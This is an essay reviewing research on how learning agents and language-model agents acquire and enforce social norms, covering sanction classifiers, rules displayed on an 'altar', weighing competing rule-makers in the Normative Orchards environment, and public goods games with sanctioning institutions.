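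Silly encounters occur in addition to the important ones. If 90% of encounters are silly, a member observes ten bystanders for every encounter in which it has something at stake, so it can learn with little risk whether the group still enforces its rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In the baseline, 60% of members were punishers, and everyone was fairly sure of this, as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. In this case, silly rules only reduced members' payoffs through the signalling they required, and groups with many such rules collapsed more often.

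Next, the researchers kept the share of punishers at 60% but made members less certain of it, giving them starting counts of 1.2 and 0.8. Members still began with an estimate of 60%, but a single encounter with a non-punisher now lowered it to 40%, whereas the confident members' estimate would have fallen only to 59%. A few chance encounters with non-punishers can therefore make members abandon a group that they would be better off staying in. When signalling was only a slight burden, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Where silly rules were scarcer, even the surviving groups had lost most of their members. Finally, the researchers cut the true share of punishers to 40%, so that members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules now collapsed faster, because their members learned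 sooner that there were too few punishers.

Learning from punishment depends largely on the assumption that a punisher punishes every violation. If people in a town enforce the rules about theft but not the dress code, a visitor who watches how they treat badly dressed people will learn nothing useful about theft.

The paper also gives a real-world example of how an observer could learn a rule from other people's reactions. Awá men in Brazil make their arrows with dark feathers only and keep them warm in smoke, although cold arrows also work. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only what helps an arrow fly would drop both practices. Its best clue that they are rules would be how the village treats one man who uses bright feathers and makes arrows 2.3 metres long, when the others' are at most 1.7 metres. His neighbours mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

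### Agents that work out what the group punishes

Köster's agents never had to work out what their group disapproved of, because the program marked the offenders for them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) did away with the designer's list of taboos. In their worlds, nothing is forbidden until the agents begin to punish it. The method has four steps:

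1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the program records what the first agent sees and whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. The program sends these records to every agent, as if news of each incident had spread by gossip.
3. Each agent uses them to train its own classifier, $\Psi$, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire.
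4. The agent receives its classifier's verdict when it chooses what to do. If it then fires, it gets a bonus for agreeing with the verdict or a deduction for going against it.

In symbols, the bonus for firing in scene $o$ is

$$\Omega(o) = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \Psi(o) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi(o) < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and an agent that doesn't fire gets nothing either way. Vinitsky and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ at twice $\alpha$. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game described earlier, $\alpha$ was 0.2, a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry. Nobody pays a price for standing by while others punish.

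The classifier's input is a single image, so it can detect an offence only if the offence leaves a visible trace. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing chocolate all over a child's face and inferring that the child ate a cookie. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably free-riding. The other game was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which the agents do best if they all concentrate on removing the same kind.

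Agents with the classifier did better in both games than ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. In Allelopathic Harvest, averaged over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field, and the agents earned more even after penalties. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from changes in whom the agents hit and when.

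Vinitsky and colleagues then tested a version of the method in the Clean Up game in which each agent could learn only from the sanctions it saw itself. The group still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as with public sanctions. Private sanctions give each classifier far fewer examples.

The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point in training. If they kept learning, the group's income rose sharply early on and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues aren't certain why, but one possible explanation they give is that once the group has suppressed a behaviour, nobody is punished for it, so the classifier gets no new examples and forgets. A newcomer to a well-behaved community has a similar problem, because it sees few punishments to learn from.

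### How a group settles on a bad norm

The classifier learns from what the agents punish at the start, when they are acting almost at random. Agents also have selfish reasons to shoot, such as keeping a rival away from a berry, and the program records those shots as disapproval too. The pattern that is slightly more common than the rest then earns a bonus, so more agents repeat it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It gets a group past the stage where planting seems pointless because nobody else is doing it, but it works the same way whichever pattern the group is converging on.

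Some of their groups settled on blue, the colour that no agent prefers. By the income figures in the previous section, switching from a blue field to a red one would leave the agents that prefer green as well off as before and double the income of the rest. But a single agent that starts planting red in a blue field gains almost nothing and becomes a target for punishment. This is a fairly mild example of a bad norm, because a blue field is still better than a mixed one. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in other games the same method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

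Tang and colleagues found a worse outcome when they tried this agent in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a small grid and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The bonus formula allows this because, if both agents punish everything, their classifiers correctly predict punishment everywhere and every shot earns $\alpha$. A larger group might be less prone to this outcome, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

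### Are the punishers just following the designer's rewards?

One could object that none of these agents has learned a norm. Köster and colleagues chose the taboo berries, programmed the environment to mark offenders, and rewarded agents for shooting them, so the agents may have learned only the reward function that the designers wrote.

The table shows how many points a punisher gains or loses in several of these communities. Each environment scores points differently, so only the direction of the change, not its size, can be compared across rows.

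| Community | For punishing a violator | For punishing anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues, poisonous berry | +15 | −20 |
| *Altared Environments*, hidden rule | +10 | −10 |
| *Altared Environments*, free sanctioning | 0 | 0 |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, Allelopathic Harvest (violator as judged by the agent's own classifier) | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | −1 | −1 |

*Altared Environments* compares two versions of Allelopathic Harvest without a displayed rule, alongside a condition with one. In the first version, punishing had no effect on the punisher's reward, and the agents failed to agree on a colour. In the second, the program rewarded agents for punishing anyone who wasn't planting red and penalised them for punishing anyone who was. Over 95% of the field turned red. Since punishing didn't reduce an agent's reward in the first version, lost reward can't explain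 the failure there. The agents had no reason to punish one neighbour rather than another. The rewards and penalties in the second version gave them both a motive to punish and information about what the rule was.

Köster and colleagues write that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, since they supplied a "hefty reward" for it from outside. This lets them study how enforcement shapes compliance once agents have a reason to punish. Apart from the poison, nothing in their payoffs rewards an agent for leaving pink berries alone. How much an agent loses by eating one depends on how well the others have learned to shoot, which changes over the course of training. The silly-rule result is also hard to predict from the payoffs. For part of training, groups with a second taboo earned more than groups without one, even though, judging by the payoffs alone, the extra taboo only gives a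 group another way to lose points.

This reply works for the claims about how agents learn. It leaves open why anyone would punish without being paid.

 

Köster and colleagues suggest possible sources of the reward, such as victims who reciprocate when others help them, or a group that punishes members who fail to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that people are motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, and their bonus represents that motive. The designer still rewards punishment in their setup, but no longer chooses what the group will forbid.

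Tang and colleagues call direct rewards for punishers "clearly unrealistic", and their own agents always pay to punish. But those agents don't choose to punish. Each one learns which of its neighbours' actions would reduce its own income most, and a formula then sets the punishment, lowering it when past punishment hasn't worked. This is closer to retaliation by a victim than to third-party punishment. Such an agent would have no reason to punish someone for breaking a silly rule, because the violation wouldn't reduce its income.

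If an experiment tests whether a newcomer can learn a community's norm, it matters little why the background agents punish. The experimenter can script them, as long as their punishments follow a pattern the newcomer could discover. But if the experiment tests whether the newcomer will help enforce the norm, rewards for punishing matter a great deal. An agent that earns 15 points for each correct punishment may punish only for the points. To find out, the experimenter would have to remove the reward, let the agent keep learning, and see whether it still punished anyone.

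## Do agents learn a norm better when the rule is displayed in the environment?

The rules are not displayed in Köster's and Vinitsky's communities. Agents learn what is forbidden from the points they win and lose, and some have to break a rule before they can learn it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that if breaking a rule is the only way to learn it, even an ideal learner will do worse than an agent that knew the rule from the start.

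A displayed rule might remove that drawback. Attaching rules to places in a simulated world is an old idea. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Environment Descriptions with a Normative Infrastructure*, by Okuyama, Bordini and Costa, proposed distributing information about norms across the environment. *Altared Environments*, which Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2024, tests whether agents that learn from reward do better with such a display. The paper is short, and its result is preliminary.

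### A patch of red berries

The world is a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, again with eight agents that prefer red and eight that prefer green. The altar is a three-by-three patch of squares in the centre of the map that displays a picture of red berries. Each agent has an initially empty memory slot. When an agent steps on the altar, the picture enters its slot and becomes part of what it observes, but the agent is not told what the picture means.

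As in Vinitsky's version, an agent's colour shows what it last planted, and grey marks a likely free-rider. Trivedi and colleagues compared the altar with the two conditions from the previous section: free sanctioning, where the agents never agreed on a colour, and a hidden rule in favour of red. In all three, an agent that is shot loses 10 points. Under the hidden rule, the shooter loses 10 points for each shot, then gains 20 if the target is not red. The altar condition keeps these payoffs and adds the altar and the memory slot.

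The sixteen agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in episodes of 2,000 steps. Their neural networks consisted of fully connected layers, which keep no information between steps, so the slot was an agent's only memory within an episode.

Trivedi and colleagues expected learning to happen in three phases. The agents would first connect the picture on the altar with the points they got for shooting, then learn to punish the right neighbours, and finally start planting red because of the punishment.

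### What happened with the altar

The altar group and the hidden-rule group both turned more than 95% of the field red by the middle of an episode, so the altar made little difference to the final state of the field. It made more difference to who did the work. Most of the altar group had stopped free-riding and planting other colours by the 400th training iteration, while several agents in the hidden-rule group were still doing one or the other after training. The altar group also moved towards a red field sooner and earned more throughout training.

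Trivedi and colleagues counted correct sanctions, incorrect sanctions and "blank" shots that hit nobody. Blank shots carried no penalty and were common. Incorrect sanctions declined in both groups. Correct sanctions kept rising in the altar group, whereas the hidden-rule agents almost stopped punishing. The hidden-rule group still had more free-riders than the altar group, so a lack of offenders can't explain why its agents stopped.

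The rise in the altar group is harder to interpret. Even an agent that plants diligently may turn grey when it eats, and a neighbour that shoots it at that moment earns 10 points, five times the value of a favourite berry. Some of the correct sanctions may therefore have hit agents that were about to plant again anyway.

The reward curves include the berries that agents ate and the points they lost by being shot, but not the points they gained or lost by shooting. The exclusion is reasonable because the designer adds the points for shooting, and does so in only two of the three conditions. Without them, every hit lowers the group's total by 10 points in every condition. If they were included, a correct hit would leave the total unchanged, because the shooter gains what the target loses, and an incorrect hit would lower it by 20. Excluding them therefore works against the altar group, which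 made more correct hits but still scored higher.

The curves also leave out the 10 points that a shooter loses for each shot, which matters for the paper's claim that agents lose less in coordinating when there is an altar. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* included the losses from punishing in the group's total, so a rule counted as beneficial only if it gained the group more than enforcing it lost. If we count the altar experiment that way and leave out the designer's 20-point reward, each hit loses the group 20 points instead of 10. The altar group's lead would shrink and might disappear.

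### The altar always shows red

The bigger problem is that the altar showed red in every experiment in the paper, including the training snapshots in the appendix. An agent that shoots everyone who isn't red will always be right, whether or not it has looked at the altar. The hidden-rule agents could learn the same habit. An agent also gets the same reward for a correct shot whether its memory slot is empty or full, so the slot can't help it predict which shots will be rewarded.

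Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the altar group did better because seeing the altar helped agents connect the norm with correct enforcement. A picture of the approved colour may have made the habit easier for a neural network to learn, even though it added no information. But the altar may also have drawn agents to the middle of the map, where they would meet and punish one another more often. The difference may also be partly luck. Results in reinforcement learning can vary a lot from one run to the next, and the researchers don't state how many times they repeated each condition.

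An easy first check would be to blank the picture but keep the patch and the memory slot. If the agents did just as well, the displayed colour would not be helping them.

An experimenter has to change what the altar shows to find out whether agents read it. The table compares three kinds of agent that training could produce. The first has memorised "shoot anyone who isn't red". The second shoots anyone whose colour differs from the altar's. The third ignores the altar and remembers which of its recent shots earned points.

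| Altar shows | Rule in force | Memorised red | Follows the altar | Follows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Right | Right | Right after some mistakes |
| Blue | Blue | Often wrong | Right | Right after some mistakes |
| Blue | Red | Right | Often wrong | Right after some mistakes |

The 2024 experiment covers only the first row, where an agent that memorised the rule and an agent that reads the altar behave identically.

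For the second row, the experimenter would change the altar and the rule together between episodes. Suppose that red, green and blue are equally likely to be the approved colour, and equally common among the agents that could be shot. The agent that memorised red would then be right about two thirds of the time, the same as an agent shooting at random, and would gain 3.3 points per hit on average. An agent that reads the altar would gain 10. Because even random shooting gains points on average, a high number of punishments would not show that an agent reads the altar, so the experimenter would have to measure how accurate the punishments were.

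The test would also be fairer and more interesting if both groups could remember their recent experience. Agents without memory can't work out the current rule from which of their recent shots were rewarded, so a group with an altar would easily beat a hidden-rule group that had no memory.

The third row tests whether an agent follows the altar only as long as the community does. A competent newcomer might reasonably trust an unenforced altar at first, but should stop once it sees other agents punishing something else. *Normative Modules* (2024) creates a similar situation for language-model agents. A chieftain announces which fruit the group should harvest, but the other members ignore the announcement and criticise anyone who obeys it, so a newcomer that believes every official announcement would do badly.

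### An altar that changes colour

The second row has since been tried, at least in part. 

In their December 2024 tutorial, Hadfield and colleagues presented a follow-up in which the altar's display changes. Seven agents share an orchard based on Commons Harvest, where an empty patch never recovers. The orchard has red, blue and green zones with two patches each, and the agents may harvest in only one zone at a time. The program chooses the open zone at random, favouring those with more apples, and chooses again when the current one runs low. The altar shows the colour of the open zone, or a yellow fire if all three zones are so depleted that nobody should harvest.

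An agent that shoots another loses 10 points, and the target is removed from the game for 25 steps. The shooter gets 20 points back if the target was harvesting in a closed zone. The hidden-rule group has the same changing rule and payoffs, but no altar.

The altar group collected significantly more apples and depleted the orchard significantly less. It also imposed more correct sanctions and fewer incorrect ones. Its agents learned to visit the altar consistently, although they could have spent that time eating.

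This is much better evidence that agents use what an altar displays, because a fixed habit of punishing one colour would not have worked. But the open zone in this orchard tends to have plenty of apples, so an agent might visit the altar just to find out where to eat, even if nobody ever punished it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the altar and removing the sanctions. If the agents kept visiting and still harvested more than the hidden-rule group, some of the benefit must have come from information about the apples.

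The hidden-rule group also had a harder task than in the original experiment, because its rule kept changing without notice. The result therefore supports displaying a rule that changes often. It is still unclear whether a display helps agents learn a lasting rule, which they could also pick up from experience.

*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, by Cheang, José and Sichman, describes another environment with a changing, visible rule. Five players take units from a shared resource, and a sixth agent, the regulator, sets a limit on how much each may take and a fine for exceeding it. Every player can see both. The program collects the fines, so no agent has to learn to punish.

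The resource grows back fastest when it is at half its capacity of 50,000 units. It then regains

$$0.3 \times 25{,}000 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{25{,}000}{50{,}000}\right) = 3{,}750$$

units each round, or 750 per player. A player can take up to 1,500, so unrestrained players would soon exhaust it. When the regulator could change the rules every 50 steps, the players took around 600,000 units per episode, compared with the 750,000 that a resource kept at half capacity would regrow over a full episode. Consumption then fell by about a third around the 4,000th episode, which Cheang and colleagues put down to unstable training. Regulators that acted only every 200 or 500 steps did worse. Heavier fines generally gave better results than light ones. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

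So learning agents can function under a displayed rule that keeps changing. But all the players could see the rule, and no group had to learn the limit from its fines alone. Players could also have learned to eat less by watching the resource level, which the regulator uses to set the limit. To measure the value of the display, an experimenter would only have to hide the limit and the fine from the players.

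### Would agents look for an altar somewhere else?

Hadfield and colleagues end their account of the orchard by asking whether agents can learn "punish what's on the altar" or will only learn to punish agents that eat a certain colour of berry. An agent that responds correctly when the altar shows red, blue, green or fire may still have learned four separate habits, one for each picture.

One way to find out would be to keep one colour off the altar until the test. The agents should have seen that colour elsewhere in the environment during training, because otherwise they might fail just because they don't recognise it. The tutorial proposes a more ambitious version: agents train with an altar in the poisonous-berry game and then move to the orchard. If they have learned what altars are for, they should reach agreement there faster than agents that have never used one.

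In *Current Research*, Hadfield describes this as a continuing project to train agents that look for such a place in any environment. Hadfield's publication list includes no later paper on altars, but it also omits the 2024 workshop paper.

An agent that could do this would still have learned under easy conditions, because each of these environments has only one altar and the designer rewards agents for enforcing whatever rule it shows.

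## Can agents tell which of several competing rule-makers a community obeys?

When there is only one altar, agents don't have to work out whose rules count. A new employee often does, because the staff handbook may give one rule about lunch breaks and the manager another, while everyone follows what the longest-serving colleague will tolerate. The employee has to watch people to find out which of these sources they take seriously.

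In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues built a test of whether language-model agents can tell which of several competing rule-makers a community obeys. They call a rule-maker, or "classification institution", authoritative if the community's members rely on its announcements when they act and when they punish, so a formal title alone does not make it authoritative.

### Too many ways to cooperate

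The test builds on the folk theorem, which says that if people expect to keep dealing with one another and care enough about the future, the threat of punishment can sustain a huge number of cooperative arrangements. One village might shun anyone who picks unripe fruit, while another allows unripe fruit but shuns anyone who picks at night. Either rule could work, but not if half a village enforces one and half enforces the other. Game theorists call the problem of getting everyone onto the same arrangement equilibrium selection.

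Sarkar and colleagues describe the problem with two linked games. In the original game, agents harvest or fish, and an agent can gain by departing from what is best for the group. In the sanction game, each agent's move is a classification, meaning a decision about which acts to treat as offences, and the agents impose costs on one another accordingly. An agent's final payoff is

$$u_i' = u_i - v_i,$$

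where $u_i$ is its payoff in the original game and $v_i$ is what the sanction game costs it. As with the boycott of a dishonest seller, cheating may still pay if only some of the others treat it as an offence.

A rule-maker can bring the agents' classifications into line by creating a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. A signal tells each agent what to do, and no agent gains by departing from it as long as the others follow it. In symbols, for every signal $s$ and every alternative classification $c_i'$,

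$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_i(c_i, c_{-i}) \mid s\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[w_i(c_i', c_{-i}) \mid s\right].$$

Here $c_i$ is the classification that the signal recommends to agent $i$, $c_{-i}$ is what it recommends to the others, and $w_i$ is the agent's payoff in the sanction game.

In an invented example, two agents, Ana and Ben, can each enforce a rule that everyone must pick apples or a rule that everyone must pick bananas. Ana prefers the apple rule and Ben prefers the banana rule, but a rule deters people only if both agents enforce it.

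| | Ben enforces apples | Ben enforces bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Ana enforces apples | Ana 3, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Ana enforces bananas | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 3 |

If Ana and Ben each pick a rule at random, they agree half the time and average 1.25. Suppose a chief tosses a coin every morning to choose between the apple rule and the banana rule, and announces the result. On a banana day, Ana would rather enforce the apple rule, but if she expects Ben to follow the announcement, she gets 2 by following it too and nothing by refusing. Ben is in the same position on apple days. Both follow the chief and average 2.5, although the chief can't punish either of them.

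A second chief with her own coin would do just as well if Ana and Ben both followed her. If they follow different chiefs, they agree only half the time and are back to 1.25. So rule-makers solve the selection problem only once the group has settled on one of them. A newcomer to an established group has to work out which one it follows.

A shared signal can also come from the model the agents run on, rather than from a chief. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and each propose one of ten names, to test whether the group would settle on one. Most groups did, largely because copies of the same model already tended to choose the same names. When each agent got the list in its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time, but they took 1.5 to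 2.6 times as long. If a newcomer ran on the same model as the members of a test community, it might fit in because it shares their tendencies. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this by fixing the members' choices in advance.

### The orchards of Skymeadow

Normative Orchards is an environment set in a farming village called Skymeadow, where agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit the group should pick. The agents then talk briefly and harvest. Sanctions consist of criticism, such as telling a neighbour that people here are supposed to pick berries.

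The members follow hard-coded policies for harvesting and criticising. The newcomer runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, and its only instruction on arrival is to "be a good citizen". The instruction doesn't specify whether a good citizen obeys the chieftain or goes along with the neighbours.

In a published transcript, Chieftain Ophilia keeps calling for apples. Four agents object that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, and then all four pick bananas. At the next step, they complain that everyone is rushing to pick apples. A newcomer that took the talk of diversity literally might pick a plum. It would do better to ignore the stated reasons and notice that apples attract criticism while bananas don't. The agents don't always act on their own criticism, either. One of them, Anthony, joins in the criticism but picks apples twice.

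### How the normative module weighs the chieftains

Sarkar and colleagues compared a plain GPT-4 agent with one that had a normative module, a set of extra steps between thinking of an action and taking it:

1. The language model proposes a possible action, such as picking plums.
2. The program asks the model whether the community would criticise this action, and whether each chieftain would.
3. The program compares the answers. A chieftain whose view matches the community's is a good guide to what members will punish, and one whose view doesn't match loses weight.
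4. The agent chooses an action, taking into account how much criticism it expects.

For the third step, the program uses the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 to combine advice from sources of unknown quality. Every source starts with the same weight and loses a fixed fraction of it after each wrong prediction. Suppose three chieftains start at 1 and, for illustration, each error halves a chieftain's weight. After 0, 2 and 4 errors, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/16.

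| Chieftain | Errors | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 19% |
| C | 4 | 0.0625 | 5% |

If B and C now call for plums and A calls for apples, the agent picks apples, because A's weight of 1 is greater than their combined 0.31. At the start, B and C together had twice A's weight, so the agent would have picked plums.

The algorithm learns quickly when one chieftain is always right. Each time the weighted vote is wrong, chieftains with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. With three chieftains, the total starts at 3 and can never fall below 1, the weight of the chieftain who is always right. The total would be at most 1.27 after three mistakes and at most 0.95 after four, so the agent can make no more than three. With ten chieftains, the limit is eight.

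This guarantee assumes that the agent knows whether members would have criticised each act. In the module, GPT-4 makes that judgement, and it can misread a conversation. The weights are also uninformative when there is only one chieftain, because that chieftain always has 100% of the total. The agent then has to rely on the other question, about what the community would criticise.

### What the newcomer did

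In the first experiment, mentioned earlier, the members ignored the village's only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed. The plain GPT-4 agent kept picking a high proportion of apples, as the chieftain asked, even when nobody else did and its neighbours objected. The agent with the module almost completely stopped picking apples when the village had five members. When the village had only one member, the agent often obeyed the chieftain, and more often when it had more kinds of fruit to choose from.

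Sarkar and colleagues call these harvests mistaken at one point, but at another they call them reasonable because a village with a single member hardly has a consensus to follow. I think "mistaken" is the better description, at least for an agent that wants to avoid criticism.

The first description fits better, at least for an agent that wants to avoid criticism, because only one member of the village criticises anyone, and that member criticises people for obeying.

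In the second experiment, several chieftains made announcements, and all the members followed the same chieftain. They picked apples, as that chieftain asked, and criticised anyone who didn't. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting. The agent without it often failed to settle on apples, especially when few members were around to criticise it.

The plain agent had trouble in both experiments, probably because it gave too much weight to official announcements, whoever made them. Being told to be a good citizen may have encouraged this. A bias toward apples in GPT-4 can't explain both results, because it would have made the plain agent do badly in the first experiment and well in the second.

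It is less clear what the successful agent learned. Ophilia calls for apples throughout the published transcript, and the reported scores in the second experiment are shares of apples. If the obeyed chieftain never changes the fruit, a newcomer can succeed by learning that people here pick apples, without knowing whose advice they follow. The altar that always showed red had the same weakness. To test for this, an experimenter could have the obeyed chieftain switch to plums one morning and record what the newcomer picks before any member has spoken or harvested. An agent that had identified the authority would switch immediately.

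It is also unclear which part of the module helped. The plain agent lacked both the weights and the questions about criticism, and the questions alone might have been enough to make GPT-4 take its neighbours into account. Testing an agent that answered the questions but kept no weights would show whether the weights added anything.

Each setting had only three repeats, and an agent that failed in a quarter of runs would have a 42% chance of completing all three without a failure. The researchers also measured behaviour only after the newcomer had settled down, which took four to eight time steps, so the scores leave out the violations it committed while learning. The scores don't by themselves support the claim that the module makes an agent identify the authority faster.

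Finally, the orchard has no social dilemma. The program tells agents that the community does better when everyone harvests the same crop, but it doesn't calculate this benefit, and the newcomer gives up nothing by picking the approved fruit. The paper's abstract links the module to higher average welfare, but the experiments didn't measure welfare. They also didn't score whom the newcomer criticised, although in the theory a rule-maker's whole purpose is to coordinate punishment. Later modules, which Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reading the Room*, edit an agent's messages to fit a group's hidden rule and don't have to choose between rule-makers.

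### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

In other research, agents choose an institution themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, adapts a 2006 experiment on people by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, only one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. Each agent then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the group's members.

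If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens gains 15.4. In the sanctioning group, an agent can spend 1 token to take 3 from another member, so the other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each. Agents can also give rewards, which cost 1 token for every token the recipient gets.

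The agents couldn't talk, but they could see anonymous records of what everyone in both groups had done in recent rounds. The prompts didn't suggest a goal or a norm. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and the figures for the models are averages over five runs.

| Players | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
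|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 92.9% by the end | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

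People at first preferred the group without sanctions but moved to the sanctioning group over time. Several of the models also ended up in the sanctioning group, but they relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people mostly punished. Contributions by o1-mini, a reasoning model, declined towards zero as its agents abandoned the sanctioning group. The two o3-mini settings in the table kept their contributions roughly fixed whatever happened. Two more reasoning models alternated between cooperation and defection, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

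Agents that join the sanctioning group can still earn little. At medium reasoning, the o3-mini agents always joined and never free-rode, yet they earned 41.5 tokens a round, barely more than the 40 that everyone gets if nobody contributes. Under the game's rules, their contributions should have brought them 46.6. They lost the difference to punishment, since each token an agent spends on punishment takes 3 more from the target. On average, each agent spent about 1.3 tokens a round punishing others, even though all of them were contributing.

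Bin Tareaf found the same kind of failure in a public goods game where agents could punish but couldn't choose their group. Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, but rose in the benchmark human experiment. The models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. All the models tested were open-weight and most were small, and larger models may behave differently.

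### When agents design the institution

The contrast between reasoning models and the rest is less clear among newer models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a public goods game. Without any institution, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

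The researchers then let the agents design an institution. In one version, each agent proposes a mediator, a published plan for playing on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision. The agents vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes takes effect. Each agent still decides whether to use it.

Suppose two cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

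Mediators recovered about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation. Contracts, in which players agree to pay one another depending on what they do, recovered about 80%. When agents changed partners every round but could see their partners' past behaviour, they recovered 23% to 32%, depending on how much history they saw. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. But GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

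Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the main institutions they study can support cooperation among selfish players, but note that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. For example, if everyone else rejects a contract, no single player gains by accepting it. Players who have an institution therefore still face the problem of selecting between equilibria.

### Recognising an authority and choosing one

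A newcomer to Skymeadow can be wrong about which chieftain the members obey, whereas an agent choosing an institution has no such fact to discover. When Llama's agents join the sanctioning group, their choice is therefore little evidence of whether they could work out what an unfamiliar group punishes. An agent might also correctly identify the chieftain the members obey and still vote for a replacement.

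The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Tewolde and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Self-interest was the most common justification for cooperating under these institutions, and conformity to a social norm almost never appeared. This is unsurprising, since the prompts told the agents to maximise their points, but it means the agents were mostly comparing payoffs.

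Elections fall somewhere in between. In the fishery with elected leaders that Faulkner and colleagues studied, only the leader sees how much everyone caught, and the leader can misreport it. Voters most often elected candidates instructed to favour the group's total reward. Members could still ignore the winner's policy, so a newcomer arriving after the vote would know who the leader was, but would have to watch the catches and listen to the discussion to learn whether members obeyed. The researchers didn't test such a newcomer. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker (2026)* combines elections with managers and lets the experimenter vary how openly agents are punished, which could make the newcomer's task easier or harder.

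In Rehm's fishery, the program carries out every law that passes, so agents don't have to guess which rules are in force. Both the note shown to voters and the timing of a removal affected how they voted. One law that removed an agent passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later.

### Divided, limited and shifting authority

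None of these experiments tests a newcomer in a community whose members disagree about whom to obey. Suppose that six members of Skymeadow follow Chieftain A and four follow Chieftain B, and that the newcomer halves a chieftain's weight each time that chieftain's announcements wrongly predict a member's reaction. A's announcements would be wrong about 40% of reactions and B's about 60%, so A would have 80% of the total weight after ten reactions and 99.9% after fifty. The newcomer would become almost certain that A was the authority, although four members in ten would still criticise it for obeying A. It would do better to learn which chieftain each member follows.

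Authority may also be limited to one subject. One chieftain might decide what people harvest while another decides who may use the well. If each is right about their own subject and wrong about the other's, they will make errors at a similar rate, and an agent that gives each chieftain a single weight will never be able to tell them apart. Separate weights for each subject would help, but the agent would first have to learn which rules belong to which subject. NormGym includes rules that reserve certain doors or seats for one social group, so Li and colleagues test whether an agent can learn that a rule depends on who is acting, but not whether it can learn that different people make the rules for different subjects.

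A change of authority would be especially hard for the weighted majority algorithm, because it never raises a weight after lowering it. Suppose A has been right for 20 steps while B has been wrong every time, and the members then switch to B. B's weight is now about a millionth of A's, and A has to make 20 errors before their weights are equal. The longer a community has been stable, the longer the agent takes to detect a change. A minimum weight of one sixteenth would shorten the delay, since the weights would be equal after four errors.

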